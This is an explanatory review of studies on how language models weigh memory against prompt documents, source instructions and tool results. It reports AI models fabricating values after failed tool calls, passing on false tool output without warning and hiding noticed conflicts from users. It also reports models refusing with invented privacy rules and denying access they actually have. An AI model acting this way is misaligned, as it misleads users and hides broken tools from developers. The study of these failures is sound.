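The wording of the question had the largest effect in the study. Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format and then with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Switching between the two formats alone changed Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by 95 points. A measurement of how much a model relies on its memory is therefore of little use to a developer whose prompts are worded differently, even when those prompts contain no instruction about which source to use.

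### Facts that change

Augenstein (2025), in the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews evidence that how often a fact changes is a better guide than its popularity to how easily a text can correct a model about it. Facts that change often were the hardest to update with a text, and facts that never change were the easiest. Going by popularity alone, a developer might expect obscure facts to be easier to correct than famous ones.

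In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) assembled about 2,500 questions on facts that stay the same, about 2,500 on facts that change, and 694 on disputed matters. For the first two groups, they estimated how changeable a fact is from how often editors had revised it on Wikidata, a public database. They then gave three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, passages containing answers, some of which they had altered.

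Their measure, the coherent persuasion score, compares the answers a model gives with and without the passage. They sampled several answers in each condition and grouped those with the same meaning, which gave R groups without the passage and U groups with it. The score is

CP = (1 / (R · U)) · Σ KL(p_r, p_u),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a group r from the first set with a group u from the second, p_r and p_u are the average probabilities that the model assigned to tokens in those groups, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A larger score means that the answers with the passage differ more from the answers without it. The score can be above zero even if the passage changes nothing, because a model that gives several different answers has pairs of groups that differ from each other.

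Jeripity Venkata quotes a correlation with persuasion of −0.27 for changeability and −0.10 for popularity. Changeability is the better predictor, but both are weak. Squaring the correlations shows that changeability accounts for about 7% of the variation in persuasion and popularity for about 1%.

Marjanović and colleagues explain the result by the training data, which contain several answers to a question whose answer has changed. A model that has learned several competing answers may be harder to shift to the one in the passage. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) supports the idea that old and new answers coexist in a model's weights. It describes cases in which a model names a former office-holder although it can also produce the newer name. Putting a date before the question brought out the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. The figure doesn't apply to outdated answers in general,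 because the cases include only newer facts that the model has in memory, and a date can't bring out a fact from after the knowledge cutoff.

The persuasion score measures how far a model's answers moved, not whether the model ended up giving the passage's answer. A low score could therefore partly reflect that the model already gave some weight to the new name, which left its answers less room to move.

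Jeripity Venkata repeated the comparison on the 450 PopQA questions and got the opposite result: popularity strongly predicted resistance, but the number of Wikidata edits did not. The two findings are compatible, because most of those questions are about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film. The edit counts also covered everything on the subject's page, so the count could be high even if the fact in question had never been revised. Changeability seems to matter where facts do change, but the direct evidence comes from three small models that are more than two years old.

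This is a problem for a product without search, because office-holders and records are the facts most likely to have changed since the cutoff. If the finding holds for current models, a pasted article will correct a model's memory of these facts less reliably than its memory of a poet's birthplace.

### When following the text is right

None of these rates is a hallucination rate, because a text that contradicts a model's memory may be correct. ChatGPT's memory wrongly gave Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly gave Preminger. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept such questions, and whenever a model's memory was false, they used the true answer in the contradicting passage. Before they filtered the questions, ChatGPT's closed-book answers were wrong about as often as they were right (44.4% against 44.6%), so many of the passages it accepted were corrections.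 Another passage in the same dataset falsely gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, so a model that accepts both passages follows the text twice but makes only one error.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a search engine that in 2024 advised users to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice was faithful to the page the system had retrieved, which was a joke on a forum. By Liu and colleagues' definition, the advice was a hallucination when judged against the real world but not against that page.

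Pham Van and Tran show with a simple model why no fixed preference can be right everywhere. Suppose a system scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and let π be the share of texts that are right. A system that applies the same rule regardless of π has an average score of

S(π) = π · S₁ + (1 − π) · S₀,

where S₁ is its score when the text is right and S₀ its score when the text is wrong. A model that always adopts the text has S₁ = 1 and S₀ = −1, so its score is 2π − 1. That is 0.8 if nine texts in ten are right and −0.4 if only three in ten are. If exactly one of the two sources is right each time, a model that always keeps to its memory scores 1 − 2π. Following the text is then the better rule when more than half of the texts are right, and keeping to memory is better when fewer are.

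GRACE is a set of questions that each come with a correct and a false version of the same background facts. In tests on this set using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the text or let the model choose the source scored between 64 and 72 on correct facts and between −57 and −74 on false ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Methods that start from the model's memory lost less on false facts but gained much less on correct ones.

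Even on questions that it could answer correctly by itself, Qwen3.5 gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time after reading false facts, although the prompt allowed it to use what it knew. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 12.0%, but it mostly declined to answer and gave a wrong answer only about 20% of the time. A memorization ratio would count only the minority of Llama's replies that gave either the remembered answer or the one in the text.

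π depends on where the texts come from. It should be close to 1 for a company's own current price list and lower for pages from an open forum. Conflicts are less common in practice than in experiments. Augenstein reports that they are rare in documents that systems actually retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a text.

A model that can't tell which source is right can still report that they disagree. Luo and colleagues found that the five newer models did so in only about a third of their multiple-choice answers, although every prompt contained a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. On more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible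 ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

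## When the prompt says which source to use

When a document contains a false claim, it may be unclear whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one. Instructions in the prompt can settle this. A law firm might tell its assistant to answer only from the contract in the prompt, while a fact-checker might ask a model to judge an article using what the model learned in training. These instructions restrict a model's sources much as a tool restriction limits its tools, but they are harder to enforce because an answer doesn't show which source it came from.

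### Why an instruction can't remove a source

A language model gives each possible next word w a probability

p(w | c, θ),

where c is the whole context and θ stands for the weights. The instruction "use only this document" becomes part of c and leaves θ as it was. The instruction "use only your own knowledge" also becomes part of c, alongside the document that the model is supposed to ignore. Training teaches models to give such instructions a lot of influence, but the unwanted source is still an input to every word. A developer who wants a model to ignore a document can delete the document. A prompt has no equivalent way to take a fact out of the weights.

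Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who placed passages before questions given to six models. In over 60% of cases, the models did not use the answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant.

### One false sentence, four tasks

In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze keep the conflicting facts the same and vary the task. They sort tasks into four kinds by the knowledge each one needs. Suppose a prompt contains the false sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Paris". Copying the sentence needs no knowledge of Einstein. Saying where he was born according to the sentence needs only the context, so "Paris" is correct. Saying where he was really born needs memory, and the correct answer is "Ulm", in Germany. Finding and correcting the mistake needs both the context and memory. Whether a model that always answers "Paris" seems reliable or gullible therefore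 depends on which of these tasks a researcher chooses.

Sun and colleagues also vary how plausible the false claim is. For a European physicist like Einstein, Paris is a more believable birthplace than the Moon. They found that a conflict hurts performance more when the task depends more on knowledge, and very little when the task needs none.

Jeripity Venkata reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that need memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting claim, a net loss of about three-fifths of the answers it would otherwise have got right. This figure needs some caution because Jeripity Venkata's reference is to a conference held in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December. Either the reference has the wrong year or the figure comes from a later version of the paper.

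### Telling a model to ignore the document

Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of instructions using 100 of the PopQA questions from the earlier experiments and the same kind of one-sentence false document. Each of the five models answered every question twice, once with a prompt that began "Based ONLY on the following document" and prohibited using any prior knowledge, and once with instructions to use its own knowledge and not the document, along with a warning that the document "may contain errors".

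Under the document-only prompt, every model that gave one of the two competing answers gave the document's. Most models hardly changed, since they had nearly always adopted the document's false answer without any instruction. Llama 4 Maverick had adopted it less often, so the instruction probably did affect that model.

Telling the model to use its own knowledge had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly always followed the text, even after first giving its own answer, but with this prompt it reportedly followed it in only 11.8% of cases. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Gemini can resist a document and defers to it only by default.

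That conclusion is fair, but the 11.8% hides something. Jeripity Venkata also gives the results separately for obscure, middling and famous subjects, and for Gemini these add up to only six replies out of 100 that adopted the false answer. Six is 11.8% of 51, so the headline figure must leave out 49 replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the remembered one. The same arithmetic works for the other four models and yields these counts for the own-knowledge prompt:

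| Model | Reported rate of following the text | Document's answer | Remembered answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini rejected the document almost every time, but it gave its remembered answer in fewer than half of its replies. The other replies could be refusals, hedged answers or new guesses, and some may be scoring errors, because the scoring method can miss short surnames. The count doesn't distinguish refusals from new guesses, although a refusal would be a good response to a question the model can't answer and a new guess could be another falsehood.

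The two open models followed the instruction much less often. DeepSeek V3 gave the document's answer 63 times out of 100 when explicitly told not to use the document. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the training that makes commercial models use a document's answer by default also makes them better at ignoring the document on request. But the comparison covers only three commercial models and two open ones, so the difference could just as easily come from these particular models.

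### How far do instructions work?

*Task Matters* and the instruction experiment both show that models don't reliably switch to the source a task calls for, but their results seem to conflict on how often this fails. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its accuracy when given a plausible false claim, while GPT-5.5 adopted a false answer only five times in 100.

Part of the gap exists because the researchers didn't count a refusal or a new wrong guess as following the document, though either one lowers accuracy. On a measure closer to accuracy, GPT-5.5 gave its remembered answer 77 times, a weaker result than a 6.1% failure rate suggests.

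The false claims also differ in plausibility. Jeripity Venkata drew the wrong names at random from answers of the same type, and some are absurd. One document names Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, as the father of the US politician Rand Paul. GPT-5.2's large fall came with highly plausible claims. Jeripity Venkata's own-knowledge prompt also warns that the document may contain errors, which hints at the answer as well as telling the model which source to use. An instruction to rely on memory is therefore likely to work less well against a convincing document than it did for the commercial models, whose rates were 6% to 12%. Testing the most plausible claims from *Task Matters* with Jeripity Venkata's prompt would measure the difference.

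### When the permitted source is empty

In the document-only test, the document always contained an answer, so a model could obey by copying it. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, studied a harder case, where the prompt forbids the model to use its memory and provides no other source for the answer. Six Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models answered 125 questions. The prompt contained either 50 short Wikidata facts relevant to the question, facts about something unrelated, or only the sentence "No facts are available." One version of the prompt told the model to answer using only the provided facts, and the other let it also use its own knowledge.

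Canedo scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the model included. If the correct answer is "Ulm" and the model writes "Ulm Germany", P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. These are the average scores:

| Facts in the prompt | Provided facts only | Own knowledge allowed |
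|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Unrelated | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 from memory, but the restriction reduced this to almost zero. A second wording of the restriction gave a similar score, 0.019. This is stronger evidence that the models follow the restriction than the document-only test gave, because here following it meant not giving answers they could otherwise produce from memory.

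The restrictive prompt also required a fixed format, with a short answer and a list of the facts used. The scoring is so sensitive to format that Canedo declines to compare the two prompts when the facts are relevant, so the gap between 0.579 and 0.627 doesn't measure the effect of the restriction. But format can't explain the near-zero scores, because answers in the same format scored 0.579 when the facts were relevant.

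A low F1 score doesn't distinguish refusals from invented answers. Both can score zero, but only invented answers are hallucinations. The format increased the risk of hallucination because it called for supporting facts when there were none, so a model that filled in that part would have had to make them up. Counting refusals separately would show whether the restriction made the models refuse more often or just give more wrong answers.

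Relevant facts don't always include the answer. Among the 43 hardest questions, only 16 came with facts that did. On all 43, the models scored 0.427 from memory and 0.270 with the facts. Canedo originally reported that the facts did harm, but retracted the finding because the models given facts had been told to use only those facts, while the models without facts were free to use their memory. When both groups had the restriction, the facts helped on questions that needed up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive. A company that tells its assistant to answer only from the company's documents should expect a similar loss where the documents have gaps.

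When models were allowed to use their own knowledge, unrelated facts lowered the score from 0.299 to 0.231, and two of the six models showed no loss. Cheng and colleagues found a much larger effect. Canedo's models are newer and had explicit permission to use their memory, but the two studies also measured different things, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

### Asking for reasons

Developers often ask a model to explain itself, hoping it will notice a mistake. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues found that explanations of the conflict made models rely more on the context, and that repeating the context's claim had the same effect. This helps when the context should decide the answer, but it harms answers that should come from memory.

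The likely reason is that both additions give the model more text supporting one answer. A prompt that states that Einstein was born in Paris and then explains how his parents came to be there mentions Paris several times and Ulm never. The fact about Ulm is still in the weights, but nothing in the prompt reinforces it. An explanation the model writes itself can have the same effect, because it becomes part of the context for the final answer. If the model first summarizes the document, it repeats the false claim before it answers.

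Such an explanation could also help memory if the model used it to recall what it knows and compare that with the document. The result probably depends on what the prompt asks the model to explain. "Quote the passage that supports your answer" directs it to the document, while "say what you know about Einstein before reading on" directs it to memory.

Canedo tested a quoting request by having models give their evidence before their answer. The evidence became slightly more faithful to the supplied facts (by 0.028), but the answers became slightly less accurate (by 0.021). Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 0.020 on two-step questions and 0.043 on three-step ones. These changes are small, and the supplied facts were relevant and true, so we can infer little about conflicts from them, though they do show that better-supported answers aren't always more accurate.

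### Two opposite failures

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can use the wrong source. It can let a strong memory override a correct fact in the prompt, or it can follow a misleading document when its own memory is missing or too weak to retrieve. A stronger instruction to trust the document would reduce the first failure and increase the second.

PRISM is a set of 9,448 test questions designed to separate the causes of a model's errors. Wu and colleagues group the questions by four causes: wrong or outdated knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Each task gets a score from 0 to 100, and the hallucination rate is 100 minus that score. The overall rate is the average across the four groups. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate of the 24 models tested, at 13.9%. This use of "hallucination" is very broad, since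 an answer that exceeds a word limit counts as one even if everything in it is true.

The benchmark rates don't measure how common the two failures are. Many questions in the group for wrong knowledge, such as one about the origin of the word "gringo", come with no document, so an error on them doesn't mean memory overrode a text. Wu and colleagues base their account of the two failures on individual cases and on attention maps, which show the words in the prompt that a model draws on.

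Their example of a text filling a gap doesn't quite fit the description. They gave Qwen3-4B a passage saying that Einstein was born in Paris and asked where he was born. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Einstein was actually born in Ulm, Germany." It then considered whether the passage was mistaken or the user was testing it, decided to follow the text because the user had provided it, and answered Paris. The model had retrieved the correct fact, but it had no instruction about which source to use and guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

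The instruction experiment gives better evidence that models take answers from the prompt when they lack the knowledge themselves. Even when Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they adopted false answers more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones. DeepSeek V3's rate was 76.5% for obscure subjects and 39.4% for famous ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 55.9% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted four false answers about obscure subjects and none about famous ones, which is too few to establish a trend for that model alone. A model that never learned who directed an obscure film can obey an instruction to answer from memory only by saying that it doesn't know.

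Models seem to override a supplied fact from memory less often when the prompt explicitly says which source to use. In Jeripity Venkata's document-only test, whenever a model gave either the document's answer or the one from memory, it gave the document's. Canedo's models hardly ever gave a correct answer from memory when restricted to unrelated facts. Both tests used short factual questions, so they would not show whether a model fills in a single date from memory when writing a long summary.

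Models do much better when the prompt tells them how to report missing knowledge. PRISM includes 109 text questions based on news and research from March to November 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. The prompt tells the model to reply "[NO_INFO]" if a question goes beyond its training data. For example, "[NO_INFO]" is the expected reply to a question asking for an assessment of Netflix's $82.7 billion acquisition of Warner Bros. ChatGPT should have given a similar answer about the capture of Maduro. All but two of the 24 models scored above 92% on these questions.

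The two exceptions were Grok 4.1, at 51.4%, and Grok 4, at 71.6%. They may have invented answers, or their training data may have covered some of the events, in which case a correct answer would count as an error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second possibility for models whose developers don't disclose a training cutoff. The high scores also have a simple alternative explanation, since a model that always replied "[NO_INFO]" would do very well on questions chosen because it shouldn't know the answers.

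### From sources to tools

The 6% to 12% failure rate of commercial models in the source experiments does not predict how often they would break an instruction such as "do not use web search". The forbidden document there is in the prompt and supplies a ready answer. A model that obeys a ban on searching has no search results to ignore. It has to avoid calling the tool, and its tendency to call it depends on its training and on the tool's name.

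A tool call is also a separate act that a harness can record and block, so a developer can enforce a ban on a tool even if the model ignores the instruction. Nobody can block a forbidden document's influence on a sentence, and that influence is hard to detect when the document and the model's memory give the same answer.

The closest comparison in PRISM is a set of prompts that forbid certain words, because a program can check for a banned word as easily as for a banned tool call. The models' rates of obeying these prompts ranged from 75.5% (GPT-5.1 and GLM-4) to 98.0% (Gemini 3 Pro). These percentages are consistent with a set of only about 49 prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

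Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to follow written restrictions of any kind. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Yin and colleagues also used. Its error rate on mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its rate of breaking instructions rose from 35.3% to 61.9%. This was one small model and one dataset, but a developer who fine-tunes a model for a product should retest whether it still follows its restrictions.

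An instruction not to use a tool also leaves open what the model should use instead. "Do not search" permits an answer from memory, so a customer who asks for today's exchange rate may get last spring's. "Do not search, and answer only from the supplied documents" forbids answers from memory too. Canedo's results suggest that recent commercial models will mostly comply by withholding what they remember, even when the documents are empty. Withholding an old exchange rate is an improvement, but the same instruction would also keep the model from telling the customer that Japan's currency is the yen.

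## When a tool returns nothing, or contradicts memory

A model can have a tool, call it correctly and still get nothing it can use. If the travel company gives its assistant web search again, the search may time out or return a page without the exchange rate, and the model then has to say that it has no rate or make one up. The search may also return a rate that differs from the one the model remembers, and the model then has to choose between them. Faulty results seem to be a major weakness in tool use. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed the tool descriptions, user requests, tool output and runtime environment for seven models, and the disturbed output did the most damage.

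### When the tool fails

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how a model responds when its tool fails. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values in fictional company systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K or the status of flight NX-1266. Because the accounts and flights don't exist, a model can't have learned the values in training. Each request comes with one tool, which the harness forces the model to call. Every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying doesn't help.

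There are eight types of failure. Two of them, server errors and timeouts, return the status "error". The other six return "ok", but the value is redacted, garbled, out of date, cut off or empty, or the field that should contain it is missing.

The researchers sorted the replies into four classes. Suppose the account service returns the status "ok" and the value `#Zx!!`. An *honest report* gives no balance and explains that the service returned something unreadable. An *unfaithful refusal* also gives no balance, but blames a limit that doesn't exist ("I am not able to access account balances"). A *hedged* reply passes on `#Zx!!` with a warning that it may be corrupted. A *fabrication* states a balance without a warning, whether the model invented it ("The current balance is $4,182.30") or copied it ("The current balance is #Zx!!"). The main measure is the dishonest rate,

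DR = (N_F + N_U) / N,

where N is the number of replies, N_F the number of fabrications and N_U the number of unfaithful refusals.

Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the prompts differ only in their instructions about the tool's output: one doesn't mention it, one instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and one words that instruction more strictly. Sethi and colleagues also tried the standard prompts of smolagents, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three software frameworks for building agents.

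| Prompt | Fabrications | All dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of tool output | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| Rely on the tool | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| Rely on the tool, stricter | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| CrewAI | 24.6% | 24.7% |

The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler procedure, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

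The status had a much larger effect than the prompt. With the instruction to rely on the tool, Gemini gave no dishonest replies when the status was "error". When the status was "ok", the dishonest rate was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for garbled ones, 18.6% for outdated ones, 14.0% for a missing field, 8.1% for empty results and 3.5% for results cut off before the value. Only one reply in 5,111 was hedged with a warning.

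The definition of fabrication inflates some of these figures because it includes placeholders, such as "Your balance is [REDACTED]", as well as invented values, such as $4,182.30. A placeholder is useless, but it can't mislead a customer the way an invented balance can. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the tested model, classified the replies, and one person reviewed a sample of only 30.

### How an order to rely on the tool produces false values

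If a prompt tells a model to base its answer on the returned value and the tool call fails, the model can comply only by treating something else as that value. The published percentages imply that fabrications rose from 58 to 96 out of 688 replies when the prompt included this instruction, while unfaithful refusals fell from 12 to 1. Fabrication also rose in three other models, by 17.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 in gpt-oss-120b.

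Dishonest replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46 to 75 of 258 when values were redacted, garbled or outdated, but stayed at 22 of 258 when results were empty, cut off or missing fields. The instruction therefore seems to have made the model pass on whatever appeared in the value's place, more than it made the model invent values. The increase for outdated values, from 7.0% to 18.6%, is the most worrying because a user can recognize `#Zx!!` as an error but not last month's balance.

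The instruction explains only part of the dishonesty. Without it, a tenth of the replies were still dishonest, and the stricter version did no more harm than the milder one. Sethi and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the prompt requires an answer and offers no alternative. They checked the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none covers what the model should do when a tool fails. CrewAI's prompt had the highest rate of dishonest replies and the firmest demand for a final answer. The best evidence for their view is that nearly all the dishonest replies disappeared when they kept the instruction but gave the model a way to declare a failure.

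### Empty results and invented privacy rules

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models. Twelve simulated business tools reported success but returned empty, garbled or incomplete data. Singh classed 56.6% of the 396 valid replies as fabrications, nearly seven times the rate for Gemini with a comparable prompt.

Much of that gap probably comes from the definition. One of Singh's examples of a fabrication is the reply that "there is no profile data available for user ID usr_4821", which presents a broken lookup as a finding about the user. But many databases also return an empty list when no record matches, so the model may have read the result correctly. The result doesn't show whether the lookup failed or found no match. When a model is asked for a patient's allergies, confusing "the lookup failed" with "none on record" could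 be dangerous.

Singh then added a common kind of safety instruction to the prompt, telling the model to put privacy and data security first and not to share restricted or confidential information. Replies that blamed a nonexistent rule rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380. In one, the model refused to give a patient's allergy history "due to privacy and security protocols". Nine of the fifteen concerned medical records, which a model could reasonably consider confidential, but the model had already tried the call and it had failed. These models denied having access that they did have, which is the opposite of o3's false claims to have tools. A user who gets such a reply will think the developer restricted the tool, and the developer may never learn that it is broken.

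### A correct memory and a wrong result

The model had no answer in memory for any of those requests. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) used 542 factual questions that a model might be able to answer from memory. They first recorded each model's closed-book answer, using a prompt that required a best guess. Then they asked again with a tool call already in the prompt. The tool returned the correct answer, a plausible wrong one, an error message or, as a control, nothing. With three wordings of the instructions, this made 542 × 4 × 3 = 6,504 cases.

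Asked who played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH, a model correctly answered Harry Morgan from memory. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model changed its answer to Stevenson.

The design separates useful deference from harmful deference, because the researchers know whether the memory and the result are correct in each case. These are the results for four small open models:

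| Model | Kept correct memory, wrong result | Followed correct result, wrong memory | Repeated wrong result, wrong memory | Declined after tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |

The models accepted results almost regardless of whether they were correct. When a model's memory was wrong, it followed a correct result only 6 to 15 points more often than a wrong one.

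Deferring to the tool was still sensible for models that could answer so few questions correctly from memory. With one wording, Llama's closed-book answer was right on 162 of the 542 questions and Qwen's on only 67. In a pilot test that allowed Qwen to reply that it didn't know, it did so on 104 of 107 questions. The models' failure to mention any disagreement is harder to justify. Two annotators read 120 replies that repeated a wrong result, and none of the replies acknowledged a conflict with the model's memory.

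In a single test, the larger Llama 3.3 70B kept a correct memory 21% of the time, more often than the small models, but declined to answer after only 44% of tool errors.

These rates depend heavily on the wrong answers the researchers chose. When annotators picked replacements for nearly all the wrong answers in an early version of the benchmark, the models repeated wrong results 15 to 22 points more often. In an earlier version, the 70B model also kept a correct memory 83.7% of the time, four times the final figure. Xie and colleagues had found the same sensitivity with false documents.

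### What a model does after an error message

The main experiment used an error message for an unavailable service. Varlamov and colleagues also tested timeout and permission-denied messages on two models, and the wording greatly affected how often the models declined to answer. Llama declined about 88% of the time after either an unavailable-service or a timeout message, but only 51% of the time after a permission-denied message. Qwen declined 89% of the time after an unavailable-service message and 43% of the time after each of the other two.

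Of these messages, a denial of permission is the closest to a tool restriction, since the tool exists but the model may not use it. On the 162 questions that Llama had answered correctly without the tool, it gave the correct answer from memory 35% of the time after this message, compared with 9% when told the service was unavailable. On the 378 questions it had got wrong, it refused to answer 54% of the time instead of 90%. That is about 40 more correct answers and 136 fewer refusals, and most of the 136 extra replies were probably wrong again.

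An "error" status does not always lead a model to answer honestly. Sethi and colleagues found that it did, but they used fictional accounts, so Gemini had no remembered balance to give instead. If a model has learned last spring's exchange rate, an error message can lead it to give that old rate.

### Conflicts in mathematics and science

Planted errors can't show how often tools and memory disagree in ordinary use. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, gave each question to a model twice, once with an instruction to use only its memory and once with an instruction to use only its tools. For a model f, a question q and a set of tools T, they count a conflict whenever

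f(q) ≠ f(q; T).

The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The two answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for the worst of the seven models. The paper reports an average of 49.8%, but the mean of its seven rates is 39.9%. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and other technical subjects, with rates often above 70% in arithmetic, and much rarer in the humanities and social sciences.

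Cheng and colleagues attribute the high rates in mathematics to the exactness of calculators, which exposes a model's approximate answers. If so, the tool should be right in most conflicts. Their results let us check this. Let u be the share of questions on which only the tool-based answer is right, and v the share on which only the answer from memory is right. When both are right or both are wrong, the choice of source doesn't affect accuracy, so a model that always follows its tools is u − v points more accurate than one that always follows its memory.

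| Model | Only tools right (u) | Only memory right (v) | Gain from following tools (u − v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 2.7% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 3.3% | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.1% | 3.0% | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.3% | 11.6% | −3.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.6% | 33.4% | −27.8 |
| Watt 8B | 4.8% | 18.9% | −14.1 |
| Groq's Llama 3 8B | 1.2% | 38.1% | −36.9 |

Using tools lowered accuracy for four of the seven models. A calculator rarely makes mistakes, so these models probably entered the wrong calculations or misread the results. A tool's reliability therefore depends partly on the model using it.

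Some of the conflicts may have nothing to do with tools. A weak model can give different answers to a hard problem when asked the same way twice, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens. For Groq's model, the two answers differed and were both wrong on 44.0% of all questions.

The study also seems to contradict *MemToC* about which source small models prefer. When Cheng and colleagues showed a model both of its answers and asked it to settle the conflict, the three smallest models almost never gave up a correct memory for a wrong tool-based answer. The small models in *MemToC* usually did. One reason may be that Cheng and colleagues put the remembered answer in the prompt, which also made models more likely to keep it in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. Their wrong tool results also came from the models' own failed attempts to use tools, and many may have looked wrong, whereas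 those in *MemToC* were designed to be plausible. The study defines its measure of preference in two different ways, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

### Correct answers that a bad tool overrides

*MemToC* put the tool call in the prompt, whereas *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) let 14 newer models make their own calls. The models used web search to answer 418 factual questions, a tool that runs code to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the work) to summarize papers and novels.

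The researchers altered what each tool returned. They rewrote search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as that a former German chancellor was still in office. They replaced one main claim in each of the sub-agent's summaries. They also multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

Each model also attempted each task three times without the tool, as a closed-book baseline. The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the false content reached the final answer. The *override rate* is the same share, counted only on tasks that the model got right in at least two of its three closed-book attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

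| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, because the right answer to a sum never changes. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems by itself, yet it gave the tool's false number on 60.2% of those (its override rate). Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 94.0% by itself but had an override rate of only 7.1%. Wrong signs were easier to detect. Across all 14 models, the override rate was 15.5% when the false number had the wrong sign and 50.9% when the sign was right. But the prompt instructed the models to use the code tool, so some may have reported its output to follow that instruction rather than because they trusted it.

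Trusting the search results is easier to defend. The altered pages never contained the correct answer, so a model that searched again only found more support for the false one. A model also has good reason to trust a search over its memory when a fact changes often, but the models' override rate was nearly as high for facts that never change (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%). All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search.

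Larger commercial models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

Across the search and arithmetic tests, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a problem in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they then gave the false number, and they had written down the correct number in 73% and 64%. Some of the problems they mentioned were only about rounding or formatting, but when a model had already written the correct number, lack of knowledge did not cause the error.

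### Does it matter that the text came from a tool?

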